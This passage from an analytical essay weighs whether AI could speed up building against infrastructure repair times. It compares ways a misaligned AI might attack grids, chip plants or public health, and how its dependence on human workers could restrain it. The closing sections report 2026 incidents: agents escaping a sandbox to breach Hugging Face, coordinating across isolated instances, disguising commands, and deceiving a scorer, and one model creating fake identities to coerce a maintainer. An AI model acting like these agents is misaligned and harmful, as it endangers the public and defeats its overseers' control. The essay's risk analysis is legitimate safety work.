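| Both kinds of work 2 times as fast | 12 | 4.5 | 3 | 19.5 |
| Only mental work 100 times as fast | 0.24 | 9 | 3 | 12.2 |
| Mental work 100 times and laboratory work 25 times as fast | 0.24 | 0.36 | 3 | 3.6 |

The twofold speedup is an estimate for current AI. The factors of 100 and 25 come from the upper range of published results, many of which are for single tasks under favorable conditions. In the fastest scenario, the three fixed months' share of the project's duration rises from 8 to 83 percent.

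Seven of the eight senior biomedical researchers surveyed thought a 25-fold speedup in carrying out experiments was too optimistic. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time. Eight is a very small sample, but each researcher had led a project of this kind from start to publication.

### Fewer experiments

Predicting which experiments are worth doing can save laboratory time. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence from laboratories where software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. To reach a given result in materials science, the software typically needed a sixth as many experiments as the method it was compared with. The savings ranged from a factor of 1.3 to 100.

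Most of these comparisons were with experiments chosen at random, which is a low bar because scientists use what they already know to choose experiments. The software's lead was smaller against human experts in a simulated search for the best temperature at which to make a material, where it needed 10 trials and they needed 13 or 14. In a harder test using past data on a chemical reaction, 50 expert chemists got 15 percent higher yields than the software in the first five experiments. By the fifteenth, the software had overtaken their average. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, while none of the chemists found them.

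Running fewer experiments doesn't always save time. Suppose each experiment takes three days, mostly waiting for a reaction. A laboratory that runs 60 randomly chosen experiments at once finishes in three days, while one that needs only ten but must see each result before choosing the next takes 30. Better prediction therefore saves the most time where equipment or materials are too scarce to run many experiments at once.

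Hebenstreit and colleagues also mention a company that used AI to develop a drug for pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease. The company reported reaching a candidate ready for preclinical testing in 18 months instead of the usual five to six years or more. That figure is the company's own, and it doesn't include any trials in people.

### Laboratories that run themselves

Automation can also make each round of experiments faster. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes how a self-driving laboratory works. The software selects an experiment and translates it into instructions for the machines, which carry it out. The software then analyzes the results, updates its model and selects the next experiment. The machines can run overnight and handle many samples at once.

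Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated chemistry system that ran 688 experiments in 8 days. One chemist working by hand, at half a day per experiment, would have taken 344 days, about 43 times as long. But the system handled 16 samples in parallel, and 43 chemists working at the same time could have matched it. A robotic system was only 1.7 times as fast as people at making a set of 20 compounds, taking 72 hours instead of 120.

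Shipping delays can offset much of the time AI saves. A protein engineering project that used AI took 6 months, including shipping delays, compared with 6 to 12 months by older methods. Its researchers thought better planning could reduce this to 2 months, and continuous operation to 1 or 2 weeks.

A more recent experiment connected GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The goal was to lower the cost of making proteins with the machinery cells normally use, but without living cells. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* reports that the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds. It beat the previous best cost after three rounds and eventually cut production costs by 40 percent. According to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the system also produced 27 percent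 more protein per liter.

The work took six months, or about a month per round, according to R&D World. The main result is a lower cost, which doesn't show how long a human team would have needed to achieve it. The cost of $422 per gram is for a single protein that laboratories commonly use for testing, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the experiment's limitations significant. Making proteins without cells avoids the wait for cells to grow, so the result provides little evidence about experiments that need living organisms.

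Mistakes in a physical laboratory can also cause delays. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or endanger people. In the GPT-5 experiment, software checked that each design was complete and valid before the machines ran it. A company that lets AI control a factory or substation would probably want more extensive checks, which would reduce the time saved.

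### Permits and factory schedules

Much institutional delay comes from waiting rather than work. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one study in which scientific peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers typically spend only about six hours on a review in each round. An AI that did those six hours of work in a minute would hardly shorten the 17 weeks if the paper still had to wait for someone to get to it.

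The same reasoning applies to permits. Ethics approval for biomedical research takes 50 to 138 days on average. AI can prepare the application and check it for missing documents, which avoids some rounds of correction, but letting it make a first decision or monitor the work continuously would save more time. Four of the seven researchers who answered the question thought a hundredfold speedup of ethics approval was plausible, which would reduce 138 days to less than a day and a half. They were judging what advanced AI could do, and the speedup would also require institutions to allow AI to do it.

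Factories can shorten their queues by losing less time between jobs. In an invented example, a plant builds machines one at a time, receives 38 orders a year and can finish 40, with both orders and completions at random intervals. By a standard result in queueing theory, the average order takes 1/(40 − 38) years, or six months, from arrival to completion. If better scheduling by AI raised the plant's capacity by 5 percent, to 42 machines a year, the average would fall to three months.

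The same gain would do much less for a plant with a large backlog. If 60 orders are waiting and 40 new ones arrive each year, a plant that finishes 42 a year needs 30 years to clear the backlog. Better scheduling can therefore keep a long queue from forming, but customers already in one, such as buyers of large transformers, need new factories or fewer competing orders.

### An industrial explosion

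AI could have a much larger effect if it expanded the supply of labor. *The industrial explosion*, from the research organization Forethought, describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, making them so productive that physical output could grow tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories, which could double in number about once a year with current physical technology. In the third, very small machines assemble almost any structure that physical laws allow.

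Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gets a similar doubling time from US government data on what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017 and on the equipment and buildings each one holds. Today, Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have no one to staff them. If factories could also build robots to staff them, nearly all output could go into growth. Binder calculates that such an economy would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he includes construction delays.

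The start would be slower, because today's economy has few robots and too few of the machine tools needed to build them. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. He assumes AI that can do all the mental work people do, and says current systems are not close to this.

In response to objections, Binder argues that a shortage of minerals would not slow growth much, because mining is only about 1 percent of output, and that an economy that gave up fossil fuels would double in closer to two years than one. Binder also argues that if robots could not do one task in twenty, people freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That reply works for tasks limited by the number of workers, but extra workers can't speed up steps that need time, such as concrete hardening.

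On regulation, he argues that a ban in one state or country would move the factories to another. This may be true of growth in general, but it does little to help a defender, because a utility that buys a transformer made abroad still needs permission to install it at home.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines the early years more closely and assumes that people still run and staff the factories. It estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Existing suppliers of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, could support at most about 500,000 robots a year. A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in Western countries, though converting a car plant may take less than a year.

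If demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They leave out robots that help build other robots, which drive the rapid growth in Binder's forecast. Both forecasts can therefore be right, theirs for the first few years and Binder's for later. Under either forecast, a defender who needs help in the first year or two after capable robots appear would have to rely mainly on human workers.

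### Delays that an emergency can remove

Some delays come from physics or biology. Cells take time to divide, an immune response takes weeks, and glue and concrete need time to cure. Engineers can sometimes switch to a faster process, as the protein researchers did by working without cells, but money alone doesn't speed up the old one. Other delays come from queues, budgets and rules, which governments have overcome in emergencies without AI.

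During the Second World War, American shipyards built more than 2,500 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, examined the records of Calship, a large yard in Los Angeles. Its first ship took 273 days to build, its last Liberty ship took 48, and the fastest build took 31. Labor per ship fell from 1.73 million hours to about 475,000. At the three other largest yards, the first ship took between 159 and 253 days and the last took between 25 and 40.

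Much of the gain came from rearranging the work. A yard's output depended mainly on how many berths it had and how long each ship occupied one. To free berths sooner, workers built large sections elsewhere in the yard, where welding was also easier, and lifted them onto the hull with cranes. Calship needed larger cranes, more welding equipment and more space for this, and about two thirds of its total investment came after the initial construction funding.

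Economists had long attributed the improvement to workers learning from experience. In his 1997 draft, Thompson found that investment, changes in production methods, lower quality and fuller use of the yard explained almost all of it. In the published version (Thompson 2001), he concludes more cautiously that estimates of learning depend on whether they include investment, and that part of the gain came from lower quality.

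More than 10 percent of the Liberty ships developed fractures, some of them disastrous, which the 1997 draft attributes to poor supervision and welders who were paid to work fast. A rushed transformer or vaccine could also fail, and the failure might not show until an emergency.

Calship didn't deliver its first ship until 413 days after work on the yard began. An emergency program like this can greatly shorten a crisis that lasts for years, but it offers little protection against harm that is mostly over within months. Some programs also take longer. Denain and Rivière note that the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, despite massive government funding and wartime urgency.

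An AI that planned such a program well might get it started sooner, for example by finding the bottleneck before the yard was built. It could also test a new layout in simulation. The program would still need cranes, steel and funding.

### Who gains from faster building

Faster building would help both attackers and defenders, but not equally. In an epidemic, it could favor defense. If infections double every five days, a vaccine that is ready on day 50 instead of day 100 arrives ten doublings earlier, and better factories don't make the virus spread faster. Defenders would gain similarly after an attack on the grid, because the damage is already done and faster building would speed up only the repair.

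The advantage shifts if the attacker also has to build. Take the earlier example of an AI that prepares for 30 months while a rival, 6 months behind, needs 18 months to install its defenses. If building becomes *s* times as fast for both, then

months to spare = (30 − 18)/s − 6

At today's speed, the defenders finish six months early. If everyone builds twice as fast, they finish just in time, and if everyone builds three times as fast, they finish two months late. Building faster doesn't shorten the rival's lag, at least if the lag comes from the extra work of making an AI trustworthy.

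Rules could widen the gap. Amodei writes that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get things done faster. A misaligned AI might do both, and it could accept a failure rate that no hospital or utility would tolerate. If it needed official permission, it could present its factories as a source of economic growth, as the AIs in *AI 2027* do.

Faster building would help defense only if it came while AI systems still depended on people and defenders used it first for standing protection. This could happen in Forethought's first stage, when people still do the physical work and can refuse to continue. If governments spent those years fitting air filters, building spare transformers and installing mechanical trips on turbines, much of the protection could be in place before robots could run an economy on their own. Focusing mainly on robot factories could instead let an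 AI attacker become independent of people before the defenses were ready.

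## What each lever would require of a misaligned AI and cost it

A two-year blackout would be a disaster for people, but it would also cut power to the data centers an AI runs on. A slow remedy therefore makes a lever dangerous only if the AI can use it and expects to gain more than it loses by doing so.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer explains what he and two colleagues concluded an AI would need to make humanity extinct. It would have to adopt that objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep operating without human support. The team thought this would be very hard but not impossible. A smaller catastrophe would require less. For example, an AI that caused a long blackout would have to keep running during the blackout, but would not have to outlast humanity.

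### Five levers compared

The table assumes an attack that affects at least a whole country, and an AI that runs in ordinary data centers and wants to keep running. Entries in italics are judgments.

| Lever | Defender's cycle | Ready stocks | Harm per day | Physical preparation | Cost to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of electricity | Days after local damage; about 2.5 years for a new large transformer | Some spares, often hard to interchange | *Rises as backup fuel runs out* | *Little if control systems are exposed, otherwise a lot* | *Very high within days* |
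| Loss of chip production | About 3 months after the Naka fire; about 4.5 years for a new plant | *Chips in use and in warehouses* | *Low at first, then rising for years* | *Usually needed to destroy a plant* | *Low at first, severe within years* |
| Damage to industrial plants | Hours to months if only the controls fail; about 5 years for a large gas turbine | *Spare parts, but few whole machines* | *Roughly constant* | Not always needed | *Depends on the plant* |
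| Epidemic | 326 days to Britain's first COVID-19 vaccine authorization; longer for mass vaccination | Respirators and filters, but no vaccine for an unfamiliar disease | Grows exponentially at first | Needed | *No damage to machines, but loss of people who run them* |
| Large-scale computer intrusion | 9 days for the median completed repair; 43 days for full remediation | Backups, if attackers have not reached them | *Varies widely* | None | *Low unless people discover it* |

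A blackout does more harm each day as backup fuel runs out. Data centers have generators too, but usually with only days of fuel, so the AI would soon lose power as well. Some attacks on the grid require only access to its control systems, but wrecking transformers at many sites would probably take people or machines on the ground.

Losing chip production would hurt an AI much more slowly, because its existing chips would keep working. GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models, last about five to seven years, according to a post by the research group AI Impacts. Suppose an AI's chips last six years and their ages are evenly spread. If all production stopped for four and a half years, a quarter of the chips would still work at the end (1.5/6). The AI could not add new chips in the meantime, but it would have years to find a solution. An attacker might halt a chip plant through its computers,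 but destroying the building and its machines would usually require physical means.

The daily harm from a damaged industrial plant is mostly the lost output that other plants can't replace, and this loss stays about the same each day until the plant is repaired. Manufacturers build large turbines to order, so whole spare machines are probably rare. The Aurora test showed that an attack may need no physical preparation. An AI could do without a paint factory, but not without the power stations and chip suppliers it relies on.

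A misaligned AI would have to do physical work to prepare an epidemic, and according to The Sociable's summary of RAND's report, it would need human help or generally capable robots to act in the physical world. Unlike a vaccine, respirators and filters can be ready before anyone identifies the virus. The virus wouldn't damage the machines, but it would make the people who operate them ill.

Breaking into computers needs no physical preparation, and the AI may end up with more computers than it started with. The daily harm depends on whether the attacker steals data or shuts systems down. The times in the table are for closing flaws, not for rebuilding after a destructive attack. Amodei considers biology the greater danger, but according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, he wrote in September 2026 that a more capable group of agents might be able to take over the whole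 internet within 6 to 12 months, using a persistent network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

If these judgments are right, a long repair time isn't enough to show that an AI would choose a lever. Transformers and chip plants take years to replace, but an AI that still depends on them would seriously harm itself by destroying them.

### Dependence on power, chips and people

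AI Impacts makes the fullest case that an AI would doom itself by killing everyone. People run the power plants, make the replacement parts, and make GPUs. The GPU supply chain is one of the most complicated ever created, with only a few key companies at each step. Engineers learn much of this work through apprenticeship and experience, so an AI could not learn it all by reading. It might work out the rest for itself, but unless it practiced first, it would be risking its future on untested skills. Practicing chip manufacture would be much easier for people to notice than lying about its aims.

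*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* similarly argues that an AI that can't replace people needs a constant supply of electricity and depends on a few vulnerable data centers. If the AI built an ordinary robot industry, others could see the construction and attack before it was finished. However, they would also have to recognize the danger, and hardly anyone does in *AI 2027*.

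A commenter on AI Impacts' post agreed that an AI would need people for some time, but thought the post exaggerated the difficulties because it didn't look for solutions from the AI's side. The AI might need only a fraction of today's industry. If most other users of electricity had shut down, a few power stations could supply its data centers, and some copies could run on solar panels and batteries. It would need its own chip plants before too many of its chips wore out, but not on the first day. Electricity is the tighter limit, because power stations need fuel and repairs long before chips need replacing.

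Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea that people would remain useful to a superintelligence. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people would only slow it down at almost any task, including building a power plant. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the same site, adds that AI companies might themselves put AIs in charge of fleets of robots. These arguments undermine any hope that AI's dependence on people will keep us safe permanently. They don't show that an AI could do without people today, and AI Impacts denies that it could.

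### How long the dependence might last

In an essay on "self-sufficient AI", Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organization METR, proposes a test: if every person suddenly died, could AI systems keep making copies of themselves indefinitely? They would need robots to maintain the power supply and, eventually, to mine quartz, make chips and build data centers. She thinks this might be possible within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

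The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance that AI will stop needing humans within 20 years at less than 10 percent, and his median estimate is 50 years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, written with Cotra, he argues that robots lack the dexterity and durability of human bodies, and that a machine doing 99 percent of a job still needs someone nearby for the rest, perhaps at a particular mine in Chile. He also suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this unwritten knowledge, and that more capable systems could learn the remaining tasks by trial and error. She thinks robots are held back more by their "brains" than by their bodies.

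Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. If the number is 30 million, it would have to halve about every eight months to fall to 1,000 within ten years, or about every 40 months to do so within 50 years. Cotra would like researchers to map the actual number and track it, because a takeover might become possible well before it reaches zero. An AI that needed only a few thousand people might coerce them or find enough willing helpers, while AI Impacts considers it much harder to control everyone with the necessary skills across today's supply chains.

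As the number falls, the cost column in the table changes too. An AI with its own power stations, chip plants and robots could cut off everyone else's electricity and keep its own. The utility would still have to wait for new transformers, so this lever, which the AI now has good reason to avoid, would become much more attractive.

### Threats and regional attacks

An AI could benefit from being able to destroy the grid without destroying it. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, an essay from the Existential Risk Observatory, criticizes RAND for concentrating on how an AI might kill everyone, when conquerors usually win by showing their strength and breaking resistance. The essay gives the example of the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. German troops had already invaded, so the bombing was not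 the only reason for the surrender, but the example shows how little destruction a threat may require.

Slow repair strengthens a threat to destroy grid equipment, because people know they would suffer the consequences for years. Spare transformers and manual controls weaken the threat. It is also less believable if the AI depends on the same grid, since carrying it out would harm the AI too. A threat to switch the power off temporarily would be more believable, because the AI could restore power when people gave in. But that threat would fail wherever crews could restore power by hand, as they did in Ukraine in 2015.

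A threat would also reveal the AI and give defenders a reason to shut down its data centers. People might refuse to yield if they expected the AI to break its promises. In the comments under Kokotajlo's repost of Buterin's essay, Thane Ruthenis argues that humanity could not enforce a deal with a superintelligence or verify that it would comply, and that any deal would end in betrayal once people were no longer useful. Frightened governments might still give in to gain time.

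A misaligned AI would lose less by attacking a single region. If its computing power were spread equally across ten regions, a blackout in one of them would remove a tenth of it, and a blackout anywhere else would remove none. The AI would still have to avoid regions with irreplaceable chip suppliers. Defenders would also recover more easily from a smaller attack, because utilities elsewhere could send spares and crews. The AI's dependence on electricity and chips may therefore limit how widely it attacks without protecting any particular region.

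### Where dependence offers less protection

The AI's own losses matter only if it cares about its future. In its post, AI Impacts assumes an AI with long-term goals, which it would have to survive to pursue. An AI without such goals would have less reason to seek power, but AI Impacts notes that some people kill others and then themselves. If an AI wanted only destruction, it might prefer to target the equipment that takes longest to replace, regardless of the effect on its data centers.

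An epidemic would leave power stations and chips intact. RAND's report considers a pandemic a more plausible route to extinction than nuclear war, but notes that its victims would include the people who maintain an AI's infrastructure. Even modest losses could interrupt a long supply chain. If chip production needs 100 companies and each has a 99 percent chance of continuing to operate, the chance that all of them do is only about 37 percent (0.99^100). This is only an illustration, because the companies' failures would not really be independent and customers could sometimes replace a supplier.

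An epidemic could sicken the people a misaligned AI depends on, which gives it a reason for restraint as long as it needs millions of them. That reason weakens as robots take over more jobs, because the AI would lose less when human workers fell ill, while vaccination would still be slow. The AI's dependence is therefore a weaker safeguard against epidemics than against blackouts, which would require it to have a separate power supply as well as its own workers.

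### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack computers, with reduced safeguards and in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. IBTimes UK reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full administrative access to one, and exposed some private data. Most of the activity came from an internal research prototype, not a public version of ChatGPT.

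The attack lasted from July 11 to 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, eight days after the attack began, and linked it to the break-in that Hugging Face had announced on July 16. Even the company running the agents took much longer to detect the attack than the attack lasted.

METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, investigated the agents' behavior. According to *The Intruder That Answers To No One*, an AND Magazine commentary that relays their findings, 1,206 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents disguised which commands they were running in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts reviewed.

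Other incidents involved Anthropic's models. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes how Mythos 5, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Anthropic found it very difficult to get the model to abandon the attack, even after telling it that the people involved were real. While generating example tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website, which marked it as spam.

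Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control* adds that a Claude agent got past a paywall to obtain aggregate voter counts in Georgia, without changing any election data. OpenAI's agents reportedly hacked websites linked to the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Mint says other companies have also disclosed incidents.

None of these accounts describes an agent taking over physical equipment such as a generator or a factory machine. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November that loss-of-control events had "so far" occurred in cyberspace, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. He said the agents in the Hugging Face incident had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

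People suspected AI again that month, when disruptions hit the US aviation authority, Microsoft and several other organizations. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin repeated a contact's suggestion that a superintelligence might be responsible, although he was 98 percent certain the disruptions were not cyberattacks. Investigators traced the aviation disruption to a router installation, Microsoft blamed a lack of network capacity, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. Officials and the companies reported no evidence of a malicious AI.

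### Intent and future reach

The known motives in the Hugging Face attack were narrow. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the agents wanted information that would help them with their assigned task. OpenAI called their actions an unintended result of trying to solve the tests, and the investigators found that the agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer rather than people. This is evidence that the agents ignored limits to achieve a given goal, not that they planned to harm people or gain lasting power.

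The other cases don't point to a single motive either. Mythos 5 persisted after being told that real people were involved, but an unreleased Anthropic model stopped an attack when it recognized that the target was real. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient but never ran them. The company suspected the behavior was a side effect of training but was uncertain.

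Some agents in the Hugging Face attack ended their own runs to gather information for the group, and called this accepting "permadeath". This is a reason not to assume that every AI will protect its own existence. But ending one run doesn't delete the model, so it shows little about whether an AI would sacrifice the data centers and power supply that all its copies need.

These incidents also can't rule out hidden aims, because an AI with a long-term plan would have reason to avoid detection. They are only the cases that someone noticed and disclosed, and they don't show how often agents behaved well in similar situations. Several came from tests that encouraged hacking, so those are poor evidence of how often ordinary agents would attempt it.

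The absence of physical damage is weak evidence of what the models could reach. In Booz Allen's mock factory, AI models had already reached real controllers, though any physical action required human approval. Mythos 5's fake identities suggest that an AI might try to manipulate people into doing what it can't do itself. Deceiving one software maintainer would still be far easier than getting steady cooperation from the workers who keep power stations and chip plants running.
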